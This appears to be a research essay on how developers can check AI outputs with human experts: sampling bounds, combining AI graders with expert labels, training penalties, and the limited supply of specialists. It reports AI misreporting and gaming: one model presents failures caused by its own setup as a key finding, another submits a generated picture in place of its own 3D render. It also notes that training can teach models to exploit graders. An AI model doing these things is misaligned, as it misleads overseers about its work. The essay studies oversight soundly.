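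This arrangement saves human time because people check only about one sentence in seven, but they never see the mistakes the AI makes confidently. By subtraction, there were about 125 of these among the 1,638 sentences people didn't check. Even flawless human checking of the 280 they did check would have left overall accuracy at about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work. People who saw its verdict and reasoning did much better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy on the 280 sentences didn't significantly improve. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. With majority votes from people who saw only this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

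The finding casts some doubt on how researchers validate AI graders. For *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed AI graders' scores and reasoning on writing tasks and agreed with about 90% of them. But the experts saw the scores and reasoning before giving their own opinion, the same arrangement that led to over-reliance in the DeepMind trial. They might have agreed less often if they had scored the writing first.

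The benefit of assistance also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone. Jain and colleagues had recruited the participants from Prolific without selecting for fact-checking skill. A physician with years of practice may benefit even less if the assistant is no better at medicine than this one was at fact-checking.

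## Checking a random sample in depth

In the DeepMind fact-checking trial, people saw only the sentences the AI was unsure about, so they never looked at its roughly 125 confident mistakes. A developer can estimate how common such mistakes are by having experts check a random sample of all outputs, including those an AI grader is sure about. If the sample is small, the experts have time to check each output in depth.

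### What 300 clean checks establish

Suppose experts check 300 random outputs and find no flaws. If 1% of all outputs were flawed, a random sample of 300 would contain no flaws only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, if experts check n random outputs and find no flaws, the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate is about 3/n.

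That assumes the checks find every flaw. If they find only a fraction d of flaws, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), or about 1.1% when d is 90%. Reaching that depth takes 4.6 hours per output for two-hour flaws, so the sample costs about $235,000. The bound hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so the same 300 checks would serve for the nine million rollouts in the earlier example, at 2.6 cents per rollout.

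The sample gives a much weaker bound for harder flaws. A 4.6-hour check finds about 21% of twenty-hour flaws, so 300 clean checks show only that fewer than about 5% of outputs contain one. If no checker can detect a flaw, the detection rate d is zero and the sample gives no bound. A developer can estimate d by planting known flaws, as contractors did with bugs in the CriticGPT study, but experts may find planted flaws more easily than natural ones.

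The search formula gives a tighter bound for shorter checks on more outputs. The same money buys 16,560 five-minute checks, and if they were all clean, the bound would be 0.44%. But this assumes five-minute checks have a depth of 4%. If reading the case takes the whole five minutes, the depth is zero and a clean result is no evidence that the outputs are sound. Long checks are less sensitive to errors in these assumptions. If the flaws take four hours to find on average instead of two, 4.6-hour checks still find 68% of them, and the bound rises only to 1.5%.

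A bound of 0.11% would take 3,000 clean checks and cost about $2.3 million. The result also applies only to the model that produced the sample. Further training changes the model and can teach it to exploit its grader, as happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. A developer would therefore need to draw new samples periodically.

### Combining expert checks with an AI grader

An AI grader can score every output for almost nothing, but its errors may favour one kind of answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that AI judges' comparisons alone contain no information about whether the judges prefer an answer for its quality or for something like its length. More comparisons don't help, but a few trusted labels make it possible to test for the bias.

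Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. Let f be the grader's verdict on an output and Y the expert's, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The grader scores N outputs, and experts and the grader both judge a separate random sample of n. The estimate of the share that is acceptable is

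(average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n outputs).

Suppose the grader approves 82% of 100,000 answers. In a random sample of 100 more, the grader approves 83 and experts approve 81. Subtracting the two-point difference from 82% gives an estimate that experts would approve 80% of the answers.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N.

With 100,000 graded answers, the second term is negligible. Expert checks alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so if the variance of the grader's errors, Var(f − Y), is a quarter of Var(Y), a quarter as many checks give the same precision. When 80% of answers are acceptable, Var(Y) is 0.16, and 400 expert checks alone give a standard error of two percentage points. If Var(f − Y) is 0.04, 100 checks combined with the grader's scores give the same standard error. At 4.6 hours per check, this lowers the cost of expert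 checks from about $313,000 to $78,000.

The method corrects the grader's bias however poor the grader is, provided the sample is random. But it treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so it can't correct their mistakes. If the experts miss one flaw in ten, the estimate will also leave out a tenth of the flaws.

A variance of 0.04 also requires a grader that disagrees with experts on only about 4% of answers. If it disagreed on 15%, split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, the saving would be just 6%. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this by adjusting how much weight the grader gets. With the best weight, the saving is about the square of the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts', or 28% in this example.

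Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the combined method on six sets of machine translations that people had scored, estimating how much better one translation system was than another. With an AI model as the only judge, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined method contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

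In small samples, the usual significance test could produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for such cases. They also recommend testing both systems on the same inputs, since using different inputs raised the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

### When the grader is no better than the model

Developers most want to measure their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, correction methods of this kind can save at most half of the expert labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Most of the models they tested are now obsolete, but the proof doesn't depend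 on specific models.

Expecting to need only a quarter of the checks is therefore optimistic for a frontier model. A more general version of the theorem implies that this requires a judge that makes at most half as many mistakes as the model. This may be possible when judging is much easier than answering, as it can be for a grader with a reference answer. But the judge must be more accurate as the model improves. If 97% of a model's answers are acceptable, a quarter of the checks will suffice only if the grader disagrees with experts on no more than about 0.7% of answers.

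A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee savings. If 90% of answers are acceptable and a grader approves a random 90%, it will agree with experts 82% of the time and have no bias on average, but its scores will contain no information about which answers are good.

Uncorrected scores can even reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions where several new models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

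Another correction starts from how often the grader accepts correct and wrong answers, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates from a sample that people have also judged. If a is the grader's overall approval rate, s the share of correct answers it accepts and w the share of wrong answers it accepts, the true share of correct answers is

(a − w)/(s − w).

The denominator is the J from Rad and colleagues' theory of training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a low J makes corrected estimates unstable. Suppose 75% of answers are correct, and the experts' sample overestimates w, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, by five percentage points. If the grader actually accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the corrected estimate is 73%. If it accepts 80% and 60%, the corrected estimate is 67%. The paper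 also advises against assuming that a correction measured on one model holds for another.

### Dividing the budget

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. Let c be the cost of a cheap rating divided by the cost of an expensive one, V the variance of the expensive ratings and E the cheap rater's mean squared error. If every output has the same chance of getting an expensive rating, the best chance is

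√(c × E/(V − E)).

If E is nearly as large as V, the cheap rater isn't worth using at all.

A verdict that costs $782 from an expert might cost a tenth of a cent from an AI grader. If E is a quarter of V, the formula gives one expert check for about every 1,500 outputs. AI grading reduces the number of expert checks a developer needs, but grading those 1,500 outputs with AI costs only about $1.50, so experts still get 99.8% of the budget.

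In one test, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. Their method matched the accuracy of using expensive ratings alone with about 40% of the budget. The expensive ratings came from another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the result doesn't show how much a developer would save on human experts. The developer also has to estimate V and E before using the formula. In another version of the test, that meant buying expensive ratings for the first 200 examples.

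*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for adjusting the division later. The share of the budget spent on expensive labels should equal the share of the uncertainty that comes from having too few of them. In its example, GPT-5 supplied 50 expensive labels and a smaller model scored 1,000 outputs. The expensive labels took about 44% of the budget but accounted for about 90% of the uncertainty, so the researchers should have bought more of them to get the most precise estimate.

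A developer that wants to detect a difference of a certain size can calculate in advance how many expert labels it will need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this and warns that counting AI predictions as expert labels leads to samples that are too small.

### Nine flaws in 100,000 outputs

A sample large enough for measurement can be far too small for training. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are flawed and experts check 1,000 outputs at random. The sample will contain about ten of the flawed outputs, and experts who catch 90% of the flaws they see will find about nine.

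The nine flaws are useful for measurement because they give an estimated flaw rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.9%. But if the developer wants to train the model by penalising each flaw the experts catch, it will have paid $782,000 for nine penalties, or about $87,000 each.

The other 991 flawed outputs keep whatever reward the automatic grader gave them. With 64 rollouts per task, 100,000 outputs come from about 1,560 tasks, and the penalties affect at most nine of those tasks. If the flaw helps an answer score well, training will reinforce the flaw about 110 times for every time it discourages the flaw.

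### Why larger penalties don't make up for rare checks

An obvious remedy is to make each penalty much larger. The economist Gary Becker made the classic case for this in law enforcement in his essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Inspectors cost much more than fines do, so a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. If people care only about the average penalty they expect, halving the chance of being caught and doubling the fine deters them just as well as before.

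Suppose a flaw raises an output's score by 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 1. If the flaw has a 0.9% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 11 points to outweigh the gain on average.

In Becker's argument, people know about the fine, so it can deter them even if they never pay it. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model only through the rewards and penalties its outputs receive, so the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it in this way. Very few flawed outputs receive the 11-point penalty.

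Large, rare penalties also make training noisy. The average penalty on a flawed output is 0.1 points, but its standard deviation is about 1.05. If experts checked every output at the same depth, a penalty of 0.11 would give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.03. A learning algorithm can average out the noise, but it needs many more flawed outputs.

Some algorithms also cancel most of the increase in the penalty. The widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the average reward for the same task from each reward, then usually divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 64 rollouts of a task would otherwise get equal rewards and one is penalised, its adjusted score is about −7.9 whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000.

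Finally, experts sometimes flag sound answers by mistake. If they do this for 1% of the 990 sound answers in the sample, about ten of them will receive the 11-point penalty, compared with nine flawed answers. A model that is penalized for giving a correct dose might learn to avoid giving doses.

The nine catches are more useful for repairing the grader. If they share a cause, a physician may be able to add a rubric item that penalises the same flaw in nearly all of the 1,000 flawed outputs.

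Becker's argument applies better to the contractors who do the checking, since they can respond to the threat of an audit. But severe penalties can still hurt honest contractors, who may lose weeks of pay if a vendor wrongly accuses them of cheating.

### Checking where graders disagree

Experts will find more flaws per hour if they concentrate on doubtful outputs, and disagreement between AI graders is an inexpensive way to find those outputs. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used this disagreement to choose cases for experts, then had AI models use the experts' feedback to revise a codebook (written instructions for labelling data). The revised codebook outperformed one that experts had developed by hand. A developer could revise rubrics in the same way.

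Such a sample gives a misleading estimate of the overall flaw rate unless the developer reweights it. Suppose graders disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and 20% of those are flawed, compared with 1% of the rest. The true rate is then 2.9%. The table compares ways to use 300 checks, assuming that the checks find every flaw.

| Disputed outputs checked | Other outputs checked | Flaws found on average | Flaw rate in the sample | Standard error after reweighting |
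|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (random sample) | 270 | 8.7 | 2.9% | 0.97 points |
| 100 | 200 | 22 | 7.3% | 0.75 points |
| 200 | 100 | 41 | 13.7% | 0.94 points |
| 300 | 0 | 60 | 20% | No valid estimate |

Reweighting counts each checked output once for every output it represents. In the third row, each checked output represents five outputs if it is disputed and 90 if it is not. The 40 flaws in disputed outputs and the single flaw elsewhere therefore represent 200 + 90 = 290 flaws, which gives the correct rate of 2.9%. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) generalises this by giving every output its own chance of being checked and dividing each checked output's result by that chance.

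The best sample for measurement differs from the one that finds the most flaws. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) explains that, to estimate an average, an output's chance of being checked should be proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. If the graders' combined verdict is "sound" for every output in the example, this rule assigns about 100 of the 300 checks to disputed outputs, as in the second row. A random sample would need about 500 checks to be as precise.

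The advantage depends on how well disagreement predicts error. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor measures of uncertainty can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals. In tests by Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, choosing uncertain cases was often little better than checking the same number at random, partly because the cheap rater's stated uncertainty predicted its errors poorly.

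Graders can also agree because they all make the same mistake. If every grader accepts the doubtful base deficit in the bicarbonate question, the answer won't be disputed, and a developer that checks only disputed outputs will miss the flaw. Reweighting won't reveal it either, because outputs with no chance of being checked contribute nothing to the estimate.

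## How many people are qualified to check

A flaw that every AI grader accepts will come to light only if someone who can recognise it looks at the output. How much of that person's time a developer can buy depends partly on what it pays. Suppose a specialty has N members, of whom a share a can find the flaws that matter. At a price of p per hour, a share w(p) of those people will take the work, and each gives t(p) hours a week. The hours available in a year are

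H(p) = 52 × N × a × w(p) × t(p).

A higher price can raise w and t within weeks, but it can't raise N until new people finish their training, and it does little to raise a.

Economists call the response to price the *elasticity of supply*, written ε (epsilon). It is the percentage by which the hours on offer rise when the price rises by 1%. If a developer pays everyone in a specialty the same rate, the raise that attracts one more hour also goes to everyone already working, so that extra hour really costs

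p × (1 + 1/ε).

When ε is large, the extra hour costs little more than p, and the developer's budget limits how many hours it can buy. When ε is close to zero, even a huge raise brings in almost nobody, so the developer is limited by the number of qualified people.

### Whether experts are scarce

According to Dagens PS, Mercor chief executive Brendan Foody claims that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in persuading experts that work is plentiful and investors that only recruitment limits Mercor's growth.

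It also leaves out the price. Customers may want 3.5 times as many hours at today's rates but far fewer at higher ones. If their budgets are fixed, the hours they want are inversely proportional to the price, and the gap closes when the price has risen by a factor of 3.5^(1/(1 + ε)), where ε is the elasticity of supply. The table starts from the working price of $170 and uses illustrative elasticities.

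| Elasticity of supply (ε) | Cost of one more hour at $170 | Price that closes the gap | Increase in hours supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $213 | $218 | 172% |
| 1 | $340 | $318 | 87% |
| 0.25 | $850 | $463 | 28% |
| 0.05 | $3,570 | $561 | 6% |

Mercor's recent growth suggests that its overall supply of experts is fairly elastic. Its revenue run rate passed $2 billion in June and reached $3 billion in November. If its average price stayed about the same, its contractors were working about 50% more hours five months later. Many of its contractors also seem to be waiting for projects, which would be odd if experts in general were scarce. A shortage in a few specialties would fit both Foody's claim and the idle contractors.

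A founder told Barber and Denain that experts are easier to find than to manage. The founder was only one of 18 interviewees, but a researcher at a smaller AI laboratory described a similar problem. The researcher had trouble finding people to oversee task construction, keep contractors motivated and make sure they had really verified their work.

Foody and the founder may disagree less than it seems, because they may mean different things by supply. There may be plenty of people with the right degree, but a vendor can list 100,000 people and still have too few whose checks are good enough to use. Interviewees also wanted task writers to know how professionals use AI tools and to have a lot of practice with frontier models, and many excellent physicians lack both.

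### From a profession to a specialty

Vendors' own counts are a poor measure of supply. Mercor has elsewhere cited 30,000 contractors and a network of more than 100,000. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* says the company had vetted 300,000 experts by 2024, and Mercor advertises "5M+" domain experts. Five million is more than twice the number of physicians (roughly a million) and lawyers (1.3 million) in the United States combined, so many of these experts must work in other occupations or other countries, and the count may include anyone who ever created a profile.

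Adding up several vendors' networks would also count some people more than once. Sara Kubik, an attorney who takes Mercor work in slow months, said she had also worked for two other AI-training companies, according to Mint.

For general medical questions, a developer is unlikely to run out of physicians. The earlier budget of $100 million buys 588,000 hours. At five hours a week each, about 2,260 physicians could supply those hours in a year, or one in 440 physicians in the United States. Some would refuse, and others would be poor checkers, but modestly higher pay should attract enough replacements.

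Far fewer people are qualified to check work on a rare inherited disorder. Suppose 1,000 specialists in the world treat it, and 100 of them will give five hours a week. They supply 26,000 hours a year, enough for about 565 checks at 46 hours each, the time it takes to find 90% of twenty-hour flaws. These checks would cost $4.4 million at the working price. A developer with $100 million could pay for them 22 times over, but the supply of specialists' hours would still limit it to about 565 checks a year.

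If half of the 100 have a blind spot for the flaw in question, the number falls to about 280. At five hours a week, one specialist needs more than nine weeks to finish each check, which is a long wait for a label when the model changes daily.

Doubling the price might bring in 200 specialists at eight hours a week, enough for about 1,800 checks. Any more hours would have to come from the time specialists spend on patients. New doctorates also add few qualified people in the short run. American universities award nearly 60,000 research doctorates a year, but a field that accounts for one in a thousand of them gains only about 60 people a year, and some of those leave the field.

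### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, which OpenAI selected after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

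If a mathematician needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, the whole set would take 14,440 hours and cost about $2.5 million at the working price. That is little money for OpenAI, but the 20 hours is an assumption and probably too low for the most important claims. Experts usually take months or years to review a major result.

An earlier proof from an OpenAI model got much more attention. In May 2026, the model solved a problem about distances between points in the plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. OpenAI sent the proof privately to mathematicians, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The table includes what a similar review of the October results might cost, at an illustrative 40 hours per person.

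| Way of checking | Hours | Cost at the working price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours per manuscript | 14,440 | $2.5 million |
| 2 hours per manuscript with a formal proof, 20 hours for the rest | about 9,000 | $1.5 million |
| Nine people for 40 hours on each of the 372 groups | about 134,000 | $22.8 million |

Even the most thorough of these would use less than a quarter of a $100 million budget. Finding the people would be much harder. Suppose 40 of the results are in a field where 30 mathematicians can follow the proofs, and each gives five hours a week. Together they could spend a total of 20 hours on each result in a little over five weeks. If nine of them spent 40 hours each on every result, with the work shared evenly across the group, checking all 40 would take nearly two years.

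Mathematicians also choose what to read. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Plenty of people will presumably volunteer to check that proof, but a correct, minor result in a small field may go unchecked for years.

#### What the checks have found

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the error broke an argument in one of them and invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

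Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI did find them that way, the episode provides little evidence of how quickly outsiders can review such work.

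Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the errors that have been found. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more will turn up. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that no computer has checked.

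About 42% of the main results come with a formal proof written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A sign error in such a proof would make the check fail. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* covers the September Navier–Stokes result, a claimed solution to a famous problem about fluid motion. It reports that OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. That suggests formal proofs could become routine.

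People still have to judge the assumptions behind a formal proof and the importance of what it proves. If that takes two hours per manuscript instead of 20, checking the whole set would take 1,444 hours if every manuscript had a formal proof. It would take about 9,000 hours at the current formalisation rate of 42%, assuming that rate applies to manuscripts. Formalising the rest would save more specialist time than any plausible recruitment drive could supply in a small field.

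But a formal proof doesn't make a paper readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and would have put it "straight into the bin" as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than usual. Bad writing increases everyone's search time, so the same mathematicians can check fewer proofs.

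The way OpenAI released the papers may also have driven away some checkers. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Anyone who follows that advice won't work for OpenAI at any price. OpenAI has promised to support workshops and conferences on the results, which might win some people back.

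### What reduces the supply

Some billed hours contain less than an hour of human judgment. A Mercor spokeswoman said in the article carried by Mint that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Its monitoring software presumably doesn't detect contractors who consult a chatbot on their phones.

A contractor who copies a model's verdict does more harm than one who does nothing, because developers use expert verdicts to correct their graders. Suppose an AI grader approves ten percentage points more answers than careful experts would. If 30% of the experts' verdicts are copied from that grader, the measured difference shrinks to seven points. The developer then thinks the grader is better than it is and may hire fewer experts.

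Weak vetting also lowers *a*. According to Contrary Research, Mercor's founders decided in 2023 that they couldn't interview everyone themselves, so they built an AI interviewer that conducts 20-minute video assessments. These assessments are a weak test of whether a physician would question a doubtful base deficit.

Suppose one applicant in five can find the flaws that matter. An interview that passed 90% of those people and 40% of the others would produce a workforce in which only 36% could find those flaws. A paid trial with planted flaws that passed 80% of the able applicants and 10% of the others would raise the share to two-thirds. The trial would cost more per applicant and turn away more of the able ones. Losing them could be a problem in a specialty with only 100 willing members, but the developer would have more reason to trust the verdicts of the people it hired.

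Some qualified people aren't free to take the work. A hospital or law firm may restrict outside jobs, and lawyers can't turn a client's confidential documents into training tasks. In a field like advanced chip design, where a few companies employ many of the specialists, employers' rules could matter far more than pay. Those companies have little reason to let their engineers teach a model what they know.

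Contracts put some people off too. Laura Kittel, an academic, read Mercor's contract as granting royalty-free rights to her existing and future papers. When she asked for a change, an AI assistant named Melvin told her by email that the contract couldn't be amended. Mercor says the terms cover only work a contractor chooses to use on a project, so she may have misread them. But academics who publish for a living will read such a clause carefully, and a higher hourly rate may not reassure them.

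Developers keep their training priorities confidential, so they can't show a difficult output to everyone in a field and ask whether anyone sees a problem. OpenAI's mathematical results got that kind of scrutiny only because OpenAI published them.

A specialist's contribution can become obsolete. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT within half an hour, Dagens PS reports. Carolina Pérez Sands, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor, said her expertise became less necessary to the model after a few weeks, according to Al Bayan.

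The experts in both cases may still be able to check answers. Grechuk has trouble writing problems the model can't solve, which is a different task from judging a solution. But vendors often hire people to do both, and someone whose projects keep ending may not be available when a harder question needs checking. Arno Solin, a professor of machine learning at Aalto University, says he wouldn't recommend a career in data labelling. Specialists who agree have little reason to become checkers.

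### What enlarges it

Higher pay works best on people who could do the work but have other uses for their time. Kubik takes projects when her law practice is slow, and an automotive journalist who lost his job after more than 20 years now spends 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written news articles. The supply of such people depends on the wider job market as well as the pay rate, and it could shrink quickly if hiring picked up.

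Recruiting through contractors is cheap by comparison. Mercor has paid a $250 referral bonus, less than the price of 90 minutes of expert work. In a specialty of 1,000 people who mostly know one another, a few referrals could reach nearly everyone.

New platforms such as LinkedIn's can find specialists who have never heard of Mercor, but they add to the total supply only if those specialists weren't already working for someone else. Otherwise, competition between platforms mainly raises experts' pay and gives developers few extra hours.

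Training new specialists takes years, but existing ones may need only days of training to check AI output. If practice on work with known flaws raises the share of flaws a group finds from 40% to 60%, the developer finds as many flaws as it would by hiring 50% more people. In a specialty with no one left to hire, this training may be the only way to find more flaws soon.

Splitting each check into parts can let a small pool of specialists cover more checks. Suppose only a fifth of a 46-hour check needs the rare specialist, and other clinicians can handle the arithmetic, the references and the routine medicine. The 100 specialists' 26,000 hours would then cover about 2,800 checks a year instead of 565. Developers would also have to pay the other clinicians, but they are much easier to find.

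Dividing the work fails when the flaw lies between the parts. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts, for example, also invalidated two papers that relied on the faulty construction. A mathematician who checked only one of those papers and took the construction as given could have approved every line. Someone has to read the whole output, and that person usually needs to be the specialist.

### Whether specialists can still judge frontier models

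More specialists can help only if they are able to judge what frontier models produce. The best recent evidence suggests that people who know a job well still find serious flaws in it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Staff held the models to the same standards as a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch AI could hand over a task only if a model scored 100%.

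GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. This flaw would have been easy to miss in a quick review, and a reader who knew little about such experiments could have found the conclusion interesting.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

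When staff reject an output in these tests, they show that they can find at least one flaw in it, but not that they found every flaw. If they missed some, the scores would be too high. The tests are therefore good evidence that experts can still reject bad work, but weaker evidence that they can certify good work.

Epoch AI also removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. A task like that needs fewer checkers as the number of flaws they can find falls.

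Human judges did better than an AI judge at evaluating work on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and product design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human evaluators judged 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's to be at least as good as a professional's. The AI judge's figures were 17.9% and 18.8%, although its developers had calibrated it to match human verdicts on earlier models.

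On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted that instead of a render of its own 3D model. An evaluator could catch this by opening the model in the right software and seeing that it was crude and untextured. The evaluator would need to know the software and have time to use it, but wouldn't need rare talent. The automated judge was still useful for comparing AI models, because it ranked them in nearly the same order as people did.

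Mathematicians, too, could still tell good proofs from bad ones in early 2026. The Sociable reports that in a test called First Proof, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten research problems, but only two held up under expert review. Those models are now well out of date, and ten proofs are far easier to review than 722.

Checking seems to be getting harder. The Decoder's *new benchmark exposes how badly ai struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks, of which the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models missed relevant files or returned unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person would notice only by combining several sources.

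Flaws of the second kind take longer to find, so a better model can reduce the number of checks specialists can complete even if none of them quit. If the mean search time for the rare disorder's flaws rose from 20 hours to 40, a check that finds 90% of them would take 92 hours, and the same 100 specialists could complete about 280 checks a year instead of 565.
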